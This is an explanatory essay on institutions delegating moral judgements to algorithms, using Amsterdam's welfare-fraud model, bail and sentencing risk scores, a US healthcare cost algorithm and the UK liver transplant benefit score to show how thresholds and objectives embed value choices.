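# Delegating Moral Judgement to Algorithms in Government, Courts and Healthcare

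## What does it mean to delegate a moral judgement to an algorithm?

Governments, courts and health insurers make a very large number of decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail and whose treatment insurance will cover. Many of these institutions now use a decision algorithm for part of this work. A decision algorithm is a fixed procedure that makes or recommends a decision about a person. It can be anything from simple arithmetic to a trained statistical model.

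Some decisions are matters of fact, such as whether a form arrived before the deadline. Others require moral judgement, which means weighing the reasons in a particular case to decide what ought to be done, or what someone deserves or is owed. A caseworker who finds an undeclared payment on a bank statement has to ask whether the claimant understood the rule, and perhaps whether repayment would leave a family unable to pay rent. An institution delegates a moral judgement when it lets an algorithm's output wholly or partly settle such a question. This can happen without anyone noticing, because the moral question may be built into what looks like a technical setting.

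### One decision, step by step

Amsterdam, for example, built a system called Smart Check for deciding whether to investigate a welfare claim, and tried it on real applicants in 2023. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the model with the city's cooperation in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, so the steps are unusually easy to follow.

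The city began with an objective, the quantity that designers build a system to maximize or minimize. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to do better than its own caseworkers. Another city might have started with a different objective, such as finding people who claim less than the law allows them.

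The designers then trained the model on past investigations, so it could learn any habit of suspicion among earlier caseworkers. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas staff working by hand had flagged only about 7 percent of people on benefits. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

The model learned from these cases to combine 15 pieces of information into a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to do or suffer something. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the sources as housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. The 15 did not include gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that other items might act as proxies (measurable stand-ins) for them.

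The city then set a threshold of 0.56, and applications that scored above it went to an investigator. This did not mean rejection, but investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home. Lighthouse Reports had found in earlier work that such investigations can be stressful and sometimes traumatising. The city's register entry describes them more mildly, as a nuisance that it would like to spare people who are entitled to help. The difference matters because whoever sets the threshold needs some view of how bad a needless investigation is.

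### Setting the threshold

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a city receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent or seriously wrong, and a model scores each claim between 0 and 1. The scores stay the same and only the threshold changes.

| Investigate claims scoring above | Claims investigated | Bad claims found | Honest claimants investigated | Bad claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 82 |
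| 0.5 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 170 | 83 | 87 | 17 |

Statisticians call an honest claimant who is investigated a "false positive" and a bad claim that is missed a "false negative". Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 33 more bad claims but leads to 67 more honest people being investigated. A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but unless it were perfect, someone would still have to choose how to trade one against the other.

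A given threshold implies a view of how bad the two harms are relative to each other. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is bad, *C* the harm of investigating an honest claimant and *M* the harm of missing a bad claim. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *C* if the city investigates and *p* × *M* if it doesn't. Ignoring staff time, investigating therefore does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*), which is the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 implies that the two harms are equal. A threshold of 0.2 implies that missing a bad claim is four times as bad as investigating an honest claimant, and 0.8 implies the reverse.

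By this calculation, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 would make a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed error. This holds only if the scores are true probabilities, and Smart Check's were probably not, because the training cases differed so much from ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold in the pilot was probably too low, because the model flagged too many people, and too many of them wrongly.

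The data cannot determine the ratio between *C* and *M*. Whoever sets the threshold makes a moral choice about every later claimant before hearing any of their cases, even if that person is a programmer who leaves the software on its default setting. Caseworkers have thresholds too, but theirs are unspoken and may shift with the workload, while a councillor can at least ask about an explicit threshold of 0.56.

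Published results often cover only one side of the trade-off between flagging innocent people and missing guilty ones. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that several Dutch councils were using software to detect welfare fraud, and that of 100 people it picked out, half were cheating. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what happened to the other 50. The figure also doesn't show how many cheats the software missed.

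### Predicting a fact and judging what is owed

Smart Check's score estimated whether an investigator would find a problem, which is close to a factual question. What the city should do about the problem is a separate question. If one claimant hid a payment and another misread the form, a perfect forecast that both files contain an error would not show that both people deserve the same treatment.

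Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, distinguish judgement from calculation, which they call "reckoning". Reckoning can include values only as fixed inputs that somebody supplied beforehand, whereas judgement includes working out which values bear on the situation. As an example, they write that during the Covid-19 pandemic, figures such as the reproduction number and hospital capacity determined the measures in some countries, while people elsewhere kept questioning the data and weighing the social and economic harms.

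In practice the two are hard to separate. The label "investigation-worthy" recorded what a caseworker had thought worth pursuing, although it sounds like a fact about the application. A model trained on such labels uses caseworkers' past judgements, good and bad, to predict how they would label a new case, without judging that case afresh.

The distinction also affects how we can tell whether a system works well. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, separated decisions under clear standards from decisions under fuzzy ones. Betting on horses has a clear standard, so a long record of winning bets is enough to show that a bettor is competent, whatever the bettor's reasons. Nobody can keep a similar tally of a professor's "correct" grades, so one has to look at the justification for each. Finding false claims is closer to betting on horses,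 and deciding whether to forgive a debt is closer to grading. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that a system predicts well, but rather weak evidence that it makes good judgements about what someone is owed.

### Degrees of delegation

Institutions can delegate a decision to an algorithm to four degrees, from least to most. The algorithm can advise an official, who considers its score alongside the rest of the file and decides. It can set a default that takes effect unless the official steps in. It can issue the decision subject to human review, meaning that a person must check it, approve it or be able to overturn it. Or the institution can send out the algorithm's decision without anyone checking it.

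One system can sit at several of these points at once. According to the Algorithm Register, Amsterdam's position was that Smart Check only advised and that no automated decision-making took place. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. That is a fair description of the benefit decision but not of the screening, because during the pilot the model fully replaced the first sift that staff had done by hand. An application that scored below the threshold went on to ordinary processing, and no investigator saw it unless a colleague in income support chose to pass it on.

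Moor warns about the phrase "the computer decided". Having the power to decide means having the authority and being in the right position, which is separate from being able to decide well. Moor imagines a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20 percent layoff. Managers chose to dismiss a fifth of the staff and to use seniority as the test, and the computer only worked out which employees had the least seniority.

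### Rules, scores and language models

In this field, "algorithm" covers three kinds of system. The oldest is a set of fixed rules written by people. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program that Moor discusses, used more than 200 such rules to choose antibiotics and could show a doctor which rules had led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases. Most rule-based systems in public administration are simpler, and several notorious ones used basic arithmetic. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised false welfare debts by dividing a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights.

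For a trained scoring model such as Smart Check, designers choose the past cases and the objective, and a statistical procedure finds the weights. Nobody writes the rule, so the moral choices lie in the selection of cases, the labels and the threshold.

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. An official can give it a whole case file, ask what the claimant deserves and receive a paragraph of reasons. This answer is much closer in form to a moral judgement than a score is. It is also harder to challenge, because there may be no single number to dispute and the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

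### Two separate worries

People who object to delegating moral judgements to algorithms usually have one of two claims in mind, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The first claim is that algorithms make outcomes worse, by wrongly accusing, refusing or detaining more people than officials would have, or by treating them more harshly. Testing this requires knowing how the officials did. In Amsterdam, the caseworkers' screening wrongly picked out women more often than men, while the first version of the model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship. After the designors corrected for this, the pilot led to more investigations and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding real problems, and the city shelved it. This result counts against that model, but a better one might have done better than the caseworkers, and the first claim would then be false for Amsterdam.

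The second claim is that people stop reasoning morally, even where the outcomes are good. Caseworkers who no longer decide hard cases may lose the ability to do so, which is known as moral deskilling, and citizens may stop expecting reasons. Moser and colleagues defend a strong version of this claim. They argue that decisions shape a society's morality as well as express it, so an organisation that mistakes reckoning for judgement may end up with only reckoning. Their essay is philosophical and offers no measurements, so it gives a reason to look for the effect but doesn't show how large it is.

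Better data and fairer thresholds would help to correct poor outcomes, but they would not prevent a loss of moral reasoning among officials. They could speed up that loss, because officials have less reason to question a system that is nearly always right.

### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Both worries appear in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 he had released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by rephrasing users' remarks as questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists proposed using such programs with patients, which appalled Weizenbaum. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* is one of several reassessments published since ChatGPT renewed interest in the subject.

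The book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises deciding as a computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning each into a number. In the welfare example, checking a score against 0.56 is deciding, but settling on 0.56 involves choosing, because it means weighing a pointless home visit against an undetected fraud. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of the book, Angus (1979) makes the related point that one can add up apples and oranges as pieces of fruit, but arithmetic cannot establish that they belong under one heading.

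Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should not be given to computers even if computers could do them. He confirmed this as a main point of his book in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), a reply to a hostile review by one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and repeated that there was no evident upper bound on a computer's intelligence. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that he considered flying a plane on a set course a proper task to hand over, but interviewing psychiatric patients doubtful even if a program could do it. He also objected to computers acting as judges. In a passage that Berry quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that they might reach correct verdicts, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

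There are two arguments here. The first, which Angus quotes, is that computers should not now be given tasks that demand wisdom because nobody now knows how to make them wise. Progress could overturn that argument. The second is meant to hold however capable computers become, and the reply to McCarthy gives part of the reason. Weizenbaum wrote that surgeons need some detachment in order to cut, but that many end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He argued that therapy by machine would teach patients to see themselves that way, and that a good cure rate would not make up for it. This is an early form of the worry about moral reasoning, and it rests more on analogy than on evidence.

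Moor was unconvinced, because "bases" might mean either a computer's inner workings or the reasons it could offer, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable. An outsider can be competent, and a foreign doctor may treat a community's illnesses better than any of its members can. Moor thought a computer's ability to judge well was something to test, and that a machine that gave outstanding legal reasons would deserve a hearing. Moor kept one absolute prohibition, that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them, but thought it would rule out very little. Yet the ratio between *C* and *M* looks like a priority among values, and if it is, even Moor's permissive view requires people to set the threshold.

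Other readers have found the book weak on politics. Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Aged Badly"), calls its argument sweeping and contradictory, and recalls the novelist Stanisław Lem's complaint that the dangers lay in the world's structures of power and not in the technology. Angus, who was more sympathetic, noticed a more central gap in the book, which explains at length what calculation leaves out but gives no positive account of judgement. Without one, it is difficult to say which parts of a caseworker's job a machine could not take over.

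## Why hand such decisions to algorithms at all?

The case for delegation starts from research on prediction that predates almost all the systems now in use. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of turning information about a person into a forecast. Grove and Meehl (1996) later defined both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, an expert thinks informally about the data and may discuss the case with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a formal procedure such as an equation combines the data, so the same inputs always give the same answer.

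To compare experts with a formula, researchers collect forecasts from both about the same people, wait for the outcome and count which was right more often. In 2000 William Grove and four colleagues published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, covering 136 such comparisons across many fields. Grove and Meehl described the mechanical method, the formula, as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical method, expert judgement. Experts did better in only about one study in twenty, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. This does not mean that experts forecast badly, but when the two are equally accurate, there is still reason to prefer the formula where it is faster and cheaper.

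Meehl allowed for an exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor knows that the professor has just broken a leg, the doctor should overrule the formula. A caseworker or judge who meets someone face to face may also learn a decisive fact that isn't in any database. Researchers can measure how often this happens and how often officials only believe that it has.

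In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid briefly put the pattern in doubt for crime when they reported that untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but in three other datasets the algorithms predicted better than people. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms, call such instant feedback unrealistic. They add that participants in these experiments see only tidy, relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick those facts out of police reports, victims' statements and people's demeanour.

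An algorithm can forecast better than people and still not forecast well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that six American pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 means that if we pick at random one defendant who later missed court and one who did not, the tool ranks the first as riskier seven times out of ten.

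### Noise

Officials can also be inconsistent, even if they are right on average. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised the word "noise" for this in a 2021 book of that name. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, while bias is error that leans in one direction. If we measure total error by squaring each error and taking the average, it splits exactly into the two parts:

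mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months, but half the judges give 18 months and half give 30. The bias is 0, the noise is 6 and the mean squared error is 36. A formula that gives everyone 27 months has a bias of 3, no noise and a mean squared error of 9. By this measure the formula is much better than the judges, although everyone it sentences serves three months too long.

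Noise is difficult to demonstrate in real courts because a judge who refuses most applicants may simply receive weaker cases. Random assignment of cases rules out that explanation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme variation between asylum and immigration judges even when cases were assigned at random, including a 2007 study of American asylum decisions by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues. An applicant's safety may therefore depend on which judge is assigned the case. The problem also appears in criminal sentencing. The economist Emily Leslie and co-authors note that criminologists in New Jersey documented wide disparities between trial judges' sentencing habits as early as 1932.

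Some of this variation comes from judges' values. A strict judge and a lenient one may have different thresholds, as two cities might for welfare investigations. Both thresholds may be reasonable, but two defendants with the same record still get different treatment for a reason unrelated to either of them. A single algorithm with a single threshold would remove this difference in treatment. That seems to merit more weight than any gain in accuracy, because treating like cases alike is itself a matter of justice.

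Human decisions may also involve less deliberation than people imagine. Judges say that they consider many factors when they set bail, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later British experiment, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of about three-quarters of participants. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) suggests that judges who are short of time and information may naturally reason by something like a rule. If so, a court that adopts a decision algorithm is sometimes replacing an unwritten rule that its judges already follow.

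### Parole before and after lunch

The most famous evidence against human judges is much weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) studied 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on two Israeli parole boards. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with a snack break and a lunch break. Prisoners succeeded about 65 percent of the time at the start of each session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65 percent after the break.

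Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier answer, which is to refuse. The argument holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. They wrote that the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, that judges did not know which case came next, and that the seriousness of the crime and the prisoner's record did not follow the same pattern as the rulings through the session.

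Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then interviewed court staff and disputed this. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held when they accounted for legal representation. But Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* that they did not report whether this made the effect any smaller.

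Part of the pattern could appear even if cases were heard in random order. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, the psychologist Andreas Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who never tires but won't start a case that looks likely to run past the break. Near the end of a session only short cases fit, and these are mostly refusals. The success rate therefore falls steeply, although the judge treats every prisoner correctly. Glöckner concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

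Hunger and fatigue may still influence judges. Chatziathanasiou objects that advocates of algorithms keep citing the study to make the courts look worse than they are, so that almost any machine seems an improvement. The right remedy also depends on why prisoners at the end of a session lose. If it is because they have no lawyer, a lawyer would help them more than a risk score would.

### The New York bail simulation

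Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) offer far better evidence in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They chose bail because the judge's task is unusually close to pure prediction. In New York City, judges were supposed to consider whether a defendant would fail to return to court if released, not how much punishment the defendant deserved. The data covered arrests from late 2008 to late 2013, about 758,000 of which involved a decision on pretrial release.

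The researchers trained a model to predict who would miss court based on defendants' current charges and past records, using data on defendants whom judges had released. The model consists of many small decision trees built one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can rank any defendant by their risk of missing court.

Testing the algorithm is harder than training it, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if they had been free. Researchers can assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but this assumption fails if the judge jailed someone because of something the file leaves out, such as a gang tattoo seen in the courtroom.

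Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. Cases are assigned more or less at random, so the two judges see similar defendants. The researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all on record, and simulate jailing the 10 the algorithm ranks as riskiest. That leaves 80 free, the same number as under the stricter judge, and the researchers can compare how many in each group missed court. There was no such record for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how risky those defendants were.

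They also had to consider that a judge might care about things the model didn't account for. A model that cut missed court dates by releasing more violent people, or by jailing more Black defendants, would be no improvement, so they checked violent crime and racial disparities separately.

In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges had, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. Measures of fairness can conflict, so an improvement on one of them does not establish that a system is fair. The judges' own decisions were a poor benchmark for racial fairness. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull,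 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the release decisions themselves, after allowing for differences in the risk of misconduct.

The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the next-riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, freeing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. A model that merely imitated the judges would have reduced crime more than they did, probably because imitation keeps a judge's general policy but removes random day-to-day variation.

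### What later studies found

The bail simulation compared an algorithm with New York's judges as a group, and assumed that they all had the same aims and the same private information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) dropped those assumptions and examined the judges one by one. It counted a judge as making systematic mistakes only if no combination of plausible preferences and private knowledge about the defendants could explain the judge's pattern of releases. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports that at least a fifth of the 25 busiest judges failed this generous test, usually because they treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The test assumes that the researchers have correctly listed the traits a judge might care about for their own sake, such as a defendant's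 age.

This supports a narrower kind of delegation than the 2018 simulation might suggest. In a 2022 draft of the same paper, Rambachan estimated the effect of letting an algorithm decide only where judges made systematic mistakes, which was among the most and least risky defendants. He estimated that this would do at least as well as the existing system, however one weighed missed court dates against detention. Replacing the judges entirely would do better or up to 25 percent worse, depending on that weighting. Choosing the weighting is the same kind of moral choice as setting Amsterdam's threshold.

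Meehl's broken-leg exception is real, but most judges who think they have found one are wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat it on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they better used information the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

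The results also depend on the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score that courts use. Replacing the judge with the score led to worse decisions about cash bail, as did replacing the judge with a large language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the score as too harsh because it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The score is a simple points system based on nine factors, much cruder than the model in the New York simulation. An official who buys a risk score because "algorithms beat experts" may be relying on evidence about a different algorithm.

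### From a better forecast to a better decision

All of Meehl's and Grove's comparisons needed an outcome that researchers could check, so the 136 studies provide very little evidence on questions that have none, such as whether to forgive a debt. Even where there are outcomes to check, someone has to choose which one to predict. A model that predicts rearrest is predicting police activity as well as crime, so it will rate people as riskier if they live where the police make more arrests. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the decision to predict at all and the choices of outcome and accuracy measure as "normative exercises", meaning that each requires a value judgement.

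Sentencing in Virginia shows how an accurate forecast can support the wrong decision. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges who received risk scores there, and estimated what would have happened if the judges had followed the scores strictly. Fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. But young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older ones. Youth predicts reoffending, but many judges also see it as a reason for mercy because young people are less to blame. The Virginia judges often departed from the scores in favour of young defendants. Those departures look like errors if only reoffending counts, but the judges may have understood the risk and decided that other things mattered too.

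Consistency also has a drawback. When officials err independently, someone wrongly refused by one may succeed with another, or on appeal. If everyone uses the same formula, the same kind of person loses every time, like the defendants in the earlier example who all serve 27 months. Until the error is fixed, the formula can harm far more people than any one bad official could. A uniform error is easier to find, and the institution can correct it for everybody at once instead of retraining hundreds of judges, but only if it looks for the error and is willing to fix it.

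Accuracy also cannot show that an institution is pursuing the right aim. The New York simulation rested on the assumption that the city should jail some people before trial because of what they might do. Dressel, who had compared COMPAS with untrained people, rejected that assumption, telling Yale Scientific, a student magazine, that nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial. New York's legislature moved partway in that direction in 2019 with a reform that largely ended bail for people accused of nonviolent crimes, whatever their predicted risk. The magazine cited a forecast that this could reduce the number of people in jail awaiting trial by 43 percent. That is about as large as the biggest cut in the simulation, and the reform required no prediction about any individual defendant, although it came with no promise that crime would stay the same.

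## How can an optimal decision be unfair or cruel?

A decision is optimal if no other available decision scores better on the chosen objective, given the data. In symbols, the optimal choice is the option *d* with the highest value of

E[*U*(*d*) | data]

where *U* is the objective and E is the average over the ways things might turn out, judging by what is on file. Somebody chose *U*, and somebody decided what to put on file, so an optimal decision can go wrong over anything that either of them left out.

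An optimal decision can be unfair or cruel if the objective measures the wrong thing, excludes later outcomes, or offsets losses to some people with gains to others, or if the data lack a fact that matters. Two healthcare systems, one American and one British, illustrate all of these problems.

### Cost in place of illness

American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many buy software to find them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product, typical of an approach that affects millions of patients. The health systems wanted to find very ill people, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost is a convenient proxy because every treatment has a bill and treating sicker people usually costs more.

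But a patient's costs also depend on how easily they can get care. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees doctors often and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. A perfect forecast of cost would give the second patient a lower score, and that patient would have to become sicker to get the same score as the first. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Black and white patients. Black patients had less access to care, which lowered spending on them, so at any given score they were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

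Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias had cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half, and that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving that help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The software added to an existing inequality in access to care by treating low spending as a sign of low need. Patients who had received too little care were therefore less likely to be offered more. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have solved this, since the gap in spending was real. Removing race from the inputs would not help much either. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that removing sensitive variables is usually ineffective and often makes things worse, and that what a model predicts often matters more for fairness than what goes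 into it. It would be better to predict illness itself.

### A five-year window

In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, replaced a regional system for allocating livers from deceased donors with a national one in 2018. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a working group set up in 2013 looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The group recommended ranking patients by "transplant benefit", which is how much longer a patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

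In practice the calculation covers only five years. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the Transplant Benefit Score as estimated five-year survival after a transplant from that donor, minus estimated five-year survival on the list. Let *S*₁(*t*) be the probability that the patient is alive *t* years from now with the transplant, and *S*₀(*t*) the probability without it. The score is then the area between the two survival curves up to year five:

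score = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

The computer scores each patient using 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, according to a commentary on the BMJ blogs. It recalculates every score for each new liver, and the hospital treating the top-ranked patient gets the offer.

No score can exceed five years. A patient who would die just over five years after the operation counts the same as one who would live fifty years. The table shows the effect for two patients, using invented figures.

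| | 25-year-old | 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without one | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1.3** | **2.5** |
| Total years left, with a transplant | 35 | 14 |
| Total years left, without one | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **30** | **11.5** |

The 60-year-old gets the liver, although the 25-year-old would gain far more from it over a lifetime. The designers set the cap at five years because they had no data beyond that. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began. The group wrote that the cap underestimated how much younger people would gain, and that long waits did particular damage to their careers and families. The designers kept the cap in both the first version of the score and a 2022 revision.

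It also undermined the reason for adopting the score. About 85 percent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival with a new liver is roughly 4.5 years for most groups. That half of the calculation therefore barely distinguishes one patient from another. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, meaning how soon someone would die without a transplant, although its designers had justified it as a measure of benefit.

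The lifetime figures in the table are illustrative, and real ones may favour the young less. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who received a transplant with patients who didn't. The gain in survival was 4.93 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.43 years for those aged 30 to 49 and 6.30 years for those aged 50 to 69. Younger people gained less than one might expect because they also survived longer without a transplant. This measure has a cut-off too, so it leaves out later decades, but counting survival over a longer period might not give the youngest patients priority.

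### The dispute over younger patients

A Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues describe, made the issue public in November 2023. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant said it was incorrect that nobody under 40 could get a liver through the score. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score and another 285 through other routes.

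Those figures disprove the claim that it was impossible, but judging whether younger patients had a fair chance would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes a 2024 modelling study in The Lancet Healthy Longevity. The study found that the predicted benefit for older patients, even some not ill enough to qualify for the list, was greater than for many younger patients in urgent need. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites a BBC report that younger people waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

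A longer wait isn't unfair in itself if the person waiting is in less danger. The charities accept that fewer people have died on the waiting list under the new scheme, and death rates there have become more equal across age groups. Narayanan and colleagues agree that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, though they suspect the gain comes from better estimates of need, from sharing livers nationally, or both. A critic of the cap therefore has to argue that the scheme could have saved those lives without putting younger patients at such a disadvantage, or that fairness to them would justify saving fewer lives.

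The service's own review moved towards the critics' position. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review in September 2025, lists recommendations to adopt a score based on need, stop using age as an unadjusted variable, and give patients a way to appeal. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2024 study, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The change will take time, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in 2026, still describes the benefit score as the method in use.

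### Facts that are missing or misleading

The score does not include quality of life. Two patients with the same test results and other inputs get the same score, even if only one of them still has a job and a social life. One patient whose testimony the charities published waited more than three years, and by the second year was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa. Some patients reported suicidal thoughts. PSC Support wants quality of life to count, but agrees that no validated tool yet exists for measuring it in this setting.

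A missing fact can also distort the data a model learns from. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications. These patients did develop fewer complications, but because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them safe. Researchers spotted the problem before anyone used the model.

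A similar oddity in the liver score affected real patients. The model predicted that, all else being equal, people with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than people without it. During roughly the first three years of the scheme, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score, which led to the 2022 revision. The designers had fitted two models to separate sets of patients, so neither looked wrong on its own. In a published defence, Raj and colleagues argued that young cancer patients have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify making some of them wait, but it doesn't make it plausible that people with cancer would survive longer on the list.

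### One person's loss and another's gain

Even if designers fixed all of this and could forecast whole lifetimes perfectly, the score would still be highest for the largest total of years, whoever received them. The American philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly endure a painful operation for better health later, because the person who suffers also benefits. Utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total well-being, applies the same reasoning to a whole society, where one person may suffer while someone else benefits. Rawls thought that this ignored the separateness of persons.

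On the liver transplant waiting list, a patient with a slow disease may lose out to someone with a higher score every time a liver becomes available. Each of those decisions could be optimal, yet the years that other people gain don't make up for the years she spends waiting. In most cases, her wait doesn't count in her favour. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says research found that counting it would not help to meet need, make better use of livers or increase benefit. But someone who has waited three years may feel that it is her turn. That is a claim about fairness between people, which none of those goals includes.

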